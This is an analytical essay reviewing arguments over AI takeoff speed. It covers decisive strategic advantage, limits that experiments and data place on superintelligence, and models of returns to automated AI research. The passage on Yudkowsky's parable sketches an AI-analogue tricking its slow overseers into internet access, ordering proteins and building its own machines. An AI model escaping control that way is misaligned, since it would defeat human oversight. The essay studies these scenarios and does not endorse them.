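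Christiano's answer weakens the analogy considerably, but it does not rule out such a discovery. Since 2021, successive language models have each attracted many users, and none has been an ASI, much as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky can accept this too, because he allows for useful systems right up to the end.

World output may not show whether AI is improving gradually either. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until an AI is capable enough to end the human economy. He argues that regulation and habit hold back weaker systems. In his example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approving and distributing it takes months. The economy could therefore miss the four-year doubling, which has not happened yet, even if AI itself improved gradually.

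### A gradual takeoff with one winner

Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to dominate the world. He measured military power with the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state outrated the whole world of thirty years earlier by at least 400 points. He asked the reader to imagine the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too.

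No country ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others, and the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress ran ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year one, and if it ran a hundred times faster, four months would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo pictured the leading AI companies keeping their research secret as progress sped up, while using everybody's published work and living on investors' or government money. The leader would only need the largest private stock of ideas on top of the public one, and would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

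In his sketch, leaks and spying cut the leader's lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That looks like a mistake, since 10 to 100 times six months is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The cars represent two projects that each rely entirely on their own discoveries. If most of what the leader uses is public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

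Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks and the rival picks up 100 public ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research speeds up tenfold, the rival gets 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. A lead equal to thirty years at the old pace would take 3,000 private ideas. If a tenth of the leader's new ideas come from its own laboratory, it adds about 110 private ideas a year at the tenfold pace and needs more than two decades to reach 3,000. At a hundred times the old pace, it would need about two and a half years, provided that it kept all its secrets and the rival discovered nothing for itself.

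Kokotajlo still believes a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that leads of four months to three years are common. He no longer thinks a leader would easily keep such a lead while the whole field accelerated. In the comments, he says his corrected argument points to almost the opposite conclusion: the more widely the research is spread, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage.

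A gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner, but only with unusually concentrated research or a state behind the project. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery". That is plausible, but it depends on politics as well as on the speed of AI progress.

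### A society of agents

Hanson and Christiano expect many projects to share the progress. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers on a Google team, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* and argue that intelligence grows by becoming more social. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger groups and better ways of organising them: language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any one life. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy as a whole.

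Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside current models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering, produce something like a debate among several points of view, although developers rewarded such models only for correct answers. Strengthening this conversational style improved accuracy on hard problems. Agents can now copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more agents, and to resemble the growth of a city more than the improvement of a single mind. They want governments to run AIs that check the AIs used by companies and other branches of government, for instance by auditing a firm's hiring algorithm.

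The experiments are good evidence that argument helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence about who will hold power, because a single company can own every participant in the debate. Twenty million artificial researchers in one company's data centres would be a society in this sense and could still give that company an overwhelming lead. The proposed checks also work only if the government's AIs are roughly as capable as the ones they audit. The case for shared progress therefore depends on having many owners of strong AI as well as many agents.

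### Why a leader would fail to keep its secrets

For many owners to have strong AI, they must either get the leader's advances or make the same discoveries themselves. Hanson's list suggests several ways this could happen. A company that sells its AI reveals something about how it works, and one that refuses to sell gives up money that could have bought more computers. Staff change jobs, spies get in, and rivals with similar designs can use even a partial leak. According to Kokotajlo, Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise.

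An AI company has far fewer secrets to keep than a whole economy. Its investors may also accept years without profit. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. When Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

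Governments may be better at this than companies. In the comments on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), one participant objected that Hanson's case is weaker against a state that has a large share of the world's research and can keep secrets, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. The participant said Hanson considered the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly and noted that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. But a secret only has to last as long as the takeoff. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, while Davidson expects AI to go from a fifth of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

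## The case that data, experiments and physical tools set the pace

Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about who would share in rapid progress, but all three think it could happen. Others doubt that progress can be so fast outside computing, because even a very intelligent machine needs data and the tools to act on it. If they are right, the leading project could have an ASI and still spend years waiting for cell cultures to grow and factories to open, which would give its rivals time to catch up.

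### Theories need experiments

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and predicts that not much will happen the next day. He is criticizing a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI goes from protein folding to the beginnings of nanotechnology within days. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism".

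Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing biology papers, because they do not contain the answer. Researchers have to run experiments, and they cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells, which would take as long as ever. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would think of, but he denies that the results would arrive at the speed of thought. Kelly (2017) later listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

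Old data sometimes contain discoveries that everybody has missed, so "nothing new" is too strong. But the principle behind it is sound, and Bayes' rule shows why. To update the odds between two hypotheses after an observation, we multiply the earlier odds by the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, this ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however long anyone thinks. A scientist may prefer the simpler hypothesis, but that preference does not come from the data. By thinking carefully, the scientist can still discover that a hypothesis never fitted the data as well as people supposed, or find an experiment for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

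Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, all are equally likely, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or a no. A researcher who tests the genes one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average, which would take about forty years. A researcher who can test any group of genes at once needs only ten, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Nine answers can distinguish only 512, so even the most intelligent researcher couldn't reliably find the gene with nine. If the researcher chooses the ten groups in advance, all ten experiments can run at the same time and the project takes one month. Kelly is right that the month remains, but it is a short delay compared with forty years.

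### How much thinking can save

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of two years of thinking and eight years of experiments. Then p is 0.2, and even infinitely fast thinking saves only two years, a speed-up of 1.25. But if better thinking also removes three quarters of the experiments, the project takes two years. The table shows how much removing experiments matters, assuming that thinking takes no time.

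| Share of experiments removed | Years left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.25 |
| Half | 4 | 2.5 |
| Three quarters | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 125 |

Kelly and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how far intelligence can replace experiments, and so about which row of the table describes a superintelligence.

The answer also affects whether one project could leave the others behind. Suppose the leader's AI thinks infinitely fast and its rival's thinks only ten times as fast as a human. If neither can skip any experiments, the leader finishes in 8 years and the rival in 8.2, a lead of about ten weeks. If the leader's AI can skip three quarters of the experiments and the rival's can't skip any, the leader finishes more than six years earlier.

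Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They divide production into physical work and intelligence work, defining the latter as work that could be done entirely online. If the two are complements, a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Smarter software can reduce waste in a car factory, but the machines still have physical limits, so each further gain in intelligence adds less output than the last. If the two are substitutes, more intelligence can make up for a lack of machines and manual labor, and output can keep rising.

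A simple version of their model gives output as

Y = (0.8 × P^ρ + 0.2 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P stands for physical inputs, I for intelligence, and ρ for how easily one can replace the other. Setting ρ to −1 makes them complements and reproduces Amdahl's law for the ten-year project. If P stays at 1 while I rises from 1 to 100, output rises by just under 25%, and no further increase in I can take it above 1.25. Setting ρ to 0.5 makes them substitutes, and the same hundredfold increase in intelligence multiplies output almost eightfold.

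Kording and Marinescu treat the two as complements in their main scenario. But the value they use for this comes from research on labour and capital in manufacturing, which provides little evidence about how many experiments an ASI could avoid. They also acknowledge that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. The ceiling exists only while physical inputs stay fixed, so an AI that could build factories and robots would raise it.

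### A mind and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, goes further than Kelly, who thinks a superhuman mind would have to wait for results. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet doubts that a mind can become vastly more intelligent without matching changes in its surroundings. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

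Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialized for particular tasks. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. Intelligence also depends on other people, since children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. He places most human problem-solving ability outside the brain, in books, computers and other people, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while every other machine runs at its old pace. He also argues that people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world if the brain were what mattered most, and they do not. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves recursively but thinks this seldom leads to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

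Chollet also appeals to a theorem that no method of solving problems can beat chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that some problems occur more often than others in the real world. His example is a biased coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for that coin. A program using Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, would do about as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it could learn any other bias too. A human would also notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. In any world where the future resembles the past, the human is the most general of the three, and that generality let people whose brains evolved on Earth walk on the Moon. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that generality stops at the human level.

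Chollet's point about clever people is not much stronger. All humans have brains of roughly the same size, speed and design, so we can infer little from the differences between them about a mind a thousand times faster or larger. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to study and taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person. No human could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters.

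This is good evidence that an AI can do without knowledge stored in human culture, but it does not answer Kelly. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could play millions of games on a computer, each a perfect experiment that cost almost nothing. Nobody has an equally exact simulator of an ageing cell. The futurist Ramez Naam, who thinks AI's self-improvement loop is still five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, likewise expects superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where software can check the answers without physical experiments.

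Yudkowsky's most useful reply is that even if Chollet is right that a mind needs some experience of any new problem, it may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, its need for experience would make no practical difference. Yudkowsky also argues that people keep finding ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. But finding ways around them takes time. The world economy still grows slowly, even with billions of people working on its bottlenecks.

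The two men also disagree about AI research itself. Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this startling and guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster. By Amdahl's formula, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time in AI research for that to happen, unless the faster researchers also reduced the computing power their experiments needed, which Yudkowsky expects them to do by running smaller ones.

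Researchers are divided in a similar way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see the latest systems first, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the split may not hold more widely.

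### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. An AI that has worked out how to run a city's electricity grid perfectly has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became powerful mainly by making tools and that AI is another tool, so they compare AI with people who have AI rather than with people who don't.

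Narayanan and Kapoor expect the move from capability to power to be slow. A review of their work in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into two parts. Lawyers have to learn what the tool is good for, and then firms, courts and legislators may have to change their rules. Such rule changes can take decades because they often need many people to act together. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Habits can also be slow to change, even when new software is easy to access. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released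 models that reason before they answer, hardly any ChatGPT users had chosen to use them.

Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra restates his argument using the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to test the cars on real roads to find out how they fail, which takes time, and the public may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about recursive self-improvement for a similar reason. They think an AI could perfect its own design and still face every obstacle outside itself.

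They also see few mental tasks at which AI could far outperform well-equipped humans, as it does in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of them. Genewein and colleagues list recent results, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI produced in a single batch. But mathematics, like chess, requires no laboratory and nobody's permission, so these results do not refute the argument about power.

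That argument explains well why hospitals and law firms change slowly, but it is less reassuring about domination, because an actor seeking control of the world would not need most of the world to adopt its technology. A government could give an ASI to its army and intelligence services without waiting for law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" external, which makes their argument partly a recommendation that an owner in a hurry could ignore. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. It warns that slowing defensive uses of AI would be dangerous while adversaries are speeding up their attacks.

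### How much a mind could infer from little data

Yudkowsky used a parable to answer the claim that data are the limit. In a world where people of Einstein's ability are common, stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second. Over a month and a half, they deliver about four million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph. Scientists study the pattern for ten years and conclude that it may show objects in a universe with different physics. More pictures arrive every ten years, and the scientists find equations that fit them. Much later, humanity works out that it lives in a simulation and that the senders are slow and not very bright. It tricks them into giving it internet access, gets one of their laboratories to make proteins it has ordered, and builds its own machines in their world. By the senders' clock, humanity has done this within three days of their first attempt to talk.

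The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since a single bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But that limit is very high, because forty ideal yes-or-no observations could pick out one possibility from a trillion. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would already be considering Einstein's general relativity by the third frame. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI that learns from data as efficiently as any mind can. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it shows how much more efficiently than humans a mind might learn, but not how much of that improvement real machines could achieve.

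The parable assumes that a few simple laws generate what the mind observes, and that the mind has years to think about each picture. The data must also contain the answer. General relativity and Newton's theory differ by only about one part in a billion in their predictions for a falling apple, which is too small a difference for any webcam to detect. The superintelligence would have thought of the right theory, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but it would need better observations to know that the theory was right. Physicists got them from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight bending around the Sun.

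The humans in the story also read the senders' physics papers and use their laboratories. A real AI would have the same advantage, because it would start with everything scientists have published. So the parable is best read as an argument that a superintelligence could get far more out of existing experiments than humans have. That could be enough for a revolution in physics, but a living cell is harder to understand, because it is the product of billions of years of accidents and no short equation describes it. Even AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on ones that scientists had spent decades measuring.

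### The marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tries to quantify how much intelligence can add. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He proposes asking how much a little more intelligence would help with each task, as economists do with labour or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots.

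Amodei lists five things that could limit what greater intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than the accelerators can test. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and intelligence cannot supply the missing precision. People also slow progress through laws, habits and rules about clinical trials. Finally, physics limits how fast signals can travel and how much computing fits into a given space.

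Much of this list overlaps with Kelly's argument, but Amodei reaches a different conclusion because he thinks most of these limits weaken with time. A clever enough scientist might replace animal experiments with cells in a dish, or design a bigger accelerator to supply the missing data. In his view, the limits would hold AI back at first, but it would increasingly find ways around them, except for the laws of physics.

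Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He says that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so the AIs could work on many at once. They would run laboratories as well as analyse data, by controlling robots or telling human assistants what to do.

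Amodei expects clinical trials to shrink too. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. A drug that worked extremely well would need a smaller trial, so better thinking can replace some experiments. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year per drug is realistic.

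His estimate assumes that scarce talent held biology back more than scarce evidence did. The CRISPR example supports this less than it seems to. It stands out because it succeeded, and part of those 25 years went into experiments to learn what CRISPR did for bacteria. Other biological curiosities led nowhere, and nobody in 1990 could have worked out by thought alone which ones would matter. The estimate also assumes that governments let the AIs build and run enough laboratories. In the ten-year project described earlier, a tenfold speed-up requires cutting experimental time by seven eighths, either by dropping experiments or by running them in parallel. That is ambitious, though the search through 1,000 genes did far better on both counts.

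Amodei is very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. For anyone hoping to dominate the world with new biology, a three-month lead at a hundred times the old pace would equal 25 years of progress at the old pace, close to the thirty-year lead that Kokotajlo thought would be decisive, but at ten times the old pace it would equal only two and a half years.

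## Do improvements in AI research outrun diminishing returns?

AI research avoids many of the delays that Kelly and Amodei describe, because its experiments run on computers instead of in cell cultures. But researchers in any field tend to find the easiest improvements first, which leaves harder problems for later. Progress in an automated laboratory will speed up if its growing workforce more than makes up for this added difficulty, and slow down if it doesn't.

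### Researchers against problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) starts with a toy example. A company's computers can run one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows enough to run two researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling requires six more papers, the two researchers need three months to achieve it. If the one after that requires 18 more, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

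Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, so progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before in the first case and only one and a half times as much in the second. Since each doubling also gives the company twice as many researchers, progress speeds up if the work required grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slows down if it grows by more.

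Economists have a standard model of research that turns this into an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research work. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder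 to find.

While humans do the research, E depends on how many of them the company hires. Under full automation it depends on the software, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour on the same computers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the toy example, λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 in the case where growth slows and 1.7 in the case where it accelerates.

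### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can use the model to estimate r before anyone automates AI research. If a technology improves at a steady rate while its research workforce grows, the extra labour must be exactly offsetting the extra difficulty. In that case, r is the number of times the technology doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort.

Ideas have become harder to find in many fields. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives several examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI comes from the economist Nicholas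 Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only because they did about eighteen times as much research.

Despite the eighteen-fold fall, the model's result supports an explosion. Eighteen times as much research is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values for computing hardware, about 7 over its history and 5 for recent AI chips, though they suspect that both are somewhat too high. But Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower if only the labour grew. Even so, semiconductors show that a technology can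 improve faster than its research gets harder.

For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson made the last estimate in the table themselves.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used in planning and logistics | 1.1 |
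| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The general estimate of 4 is the roughest. It comes from dividing 28%, the yearly efficiency gain of the typical algorithm for large problems, by about 7%, the yearly growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table, but its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

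They then raise their estimate for two reasons. First, developers also improve their systems after the main training run, for example by teaching them to use tools, and these gains multiply the gains in training. Second, research produces new abilities as well as lower costs. Accounting for each of these might double r, so Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4. But researchers made all the historical discoveries while their computing power was growing rapidly. For a company whose hardware stays the same, Eth and Davidson reduce the guess to between 0.5 and 2, so progress may or may not accelerate.

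Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1, and its lower end is close to 1.

Ho and Whitfill also had no direct record of how much labour went into each field, so they inferred it from published papers. Suppose that software in some field doubled in efficiency six times while the number of people publishing in the field doubled four times. That gives an r of 1.5. But this count can miss contributors, because language models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as the shortcuts between layers that computer vision researchers made popular. If the number of people who contributed actually doubled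 only three times, r would be 2, and if it doubled eight times because companies hired many people who never published, r would be only 0.75. The estimate can therefore cross the threshold without any change in the software.

The efficiency estimates have a different weakness, which is that they mostly concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of artificial researchers a company can deploy depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running. The evidence makes an r above 1 a reasonable guess for today's AI research, but it is too weak to rule out progress fizzling out.

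### How soon the pace would increase tenfold

Even if r is above 1, acceleration could be fast or slow. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, which is roughly how long the efficiency of training now takes to double through better software alone. The growth rate has risen tenfold after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the time:

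4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Halving both exponents, to 0.70 for λ and 0.505 for β, leaves r at about 1.39 but reduces the difference between them to 0.195. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before, and progress takes about 32 months to reach the tenfold pace. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

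A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, since the usual model takes λ to be at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if newcomers made everyone else more productive rather than less. The table holds r at about 1.39 and shows how the other results depend on λ.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings before the pace is tenfold | Months |
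|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | 17 | 32 |

In the slower versions, software also has to improve much more before progress is ten times as fast. It has to become about 130,000 times better (17 doublings), compared with about 370 times better (8.5 doublings) in the faster version. The more improvement an explosion needs, the more likely it is to reach some limit first.

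The exponents also affect the chances of a single winner. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. At today's steady pace, the leader's software would always be about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. After 17 months of acceleration, it would be about 11 times as good with the exponents in the first row, but only about twice as good with those in the last row, which may still leave the rival able to compete.

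These calculations start from today's pace of progress, but an initial jump in speed from automating research matters as much as the acceleration that follows it. If full automation immediately made research eight times faster, every doubling would take an eighth as long, and the tenfold increase after that jump would take about two months instead of 17.

### Why generation time matters

As in the earlier toy calculation, software quality in these accelerating examples would become infinite on a particular date if nothing intervened. On a graph, that date would be a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anybody working on these models believes this will happen, and shows that growth can be faster than exponential without it. For example, if software quality, A, improves at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth rate keeps rising forever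 but A never becomes infinite.

Only a narrow range of smooth equations behaves like this. Ord argues that this behaviour becomes the normal case once the model includes generation time, because a company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help build the next.

Suppose each generation takes three months. The first doubles the quality of the software, and each later generation brings twice as many doublings as the one before. The first four generations multiply quality by 2, 4, 16 and 256, so after a year the software is about 33,000 times better. By the fourth generation, the average doubling time has fallen from three months to about eleven days. But quality remains finite on any later date, because only a finite number of generations can come before it.

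To reach infinity by a fixed date, the company would have to get through infinitely many generations by then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough. If generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the hundredth taking a hundredth as long as the first, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. Ord finds that no amount of improvement per generation can produce an asymptote when generation times shrink this slowly.

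He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. He describes a possible course in which human researchers first produce steady exponential growth, which then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth is again steady and exponential, but much faster, and it eventually levels off.

This removes the infinity but barely helps a rival. In the example with three-month generations, a competitor one generation behind at the end of the year would have software 256 times worse than the leader's.

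In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) also finds that the time needed to produce a successor limits how fast the feedback can grow, however much research a company does. His model has its own threshold, which is reached when each improvement leads to one further improvement after allowing for rising difficulty. Unlike the other models, it includes several companies that learn from one another.

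Suppose, using invented numbers, that each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other company, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Progress would die out at either company alone, but together they get 1.2 further improvements from each one, so the industry accelerates. With these numbers, a leader that kept its discoveries secret and learnt nothing from others would not get an explosion, which is close to what Hanson expects. A company could accelerate alone if each of its improvements led to 1.2 more within the company. Burtsev does not estimate these numbers for real companies, so his model shows only that an explosion could be a property of the whole industry.

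### More researchers or better ones

The standard model adds all research labour into a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

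Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, so writing better code with the same computing power counts as efficiency.

Suppose a company's project consists of 90 hours of programming, which AI can do, followed by 10 hours of choosing the next experiments, which only humans can do. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient, the programming takes about five minutes, but the project still takes ten hours, and further gains in efficiency save almost nothing. Now suppose instead that AI learns to choose experiments but becomes no more efficient. Humans no longer delay the project, but the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. It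 gets a one-time speedup, after which the same workforce faces increasingly hard problems. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep becoming more efficient, so that the company can run more AI researchers, and more capable, so that less of the work requires humans.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r, and the outcome depends on the lower one. The work that AI does with the same computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. He divides the logarithms of these growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, to get an r of 1.07 for efficiency.

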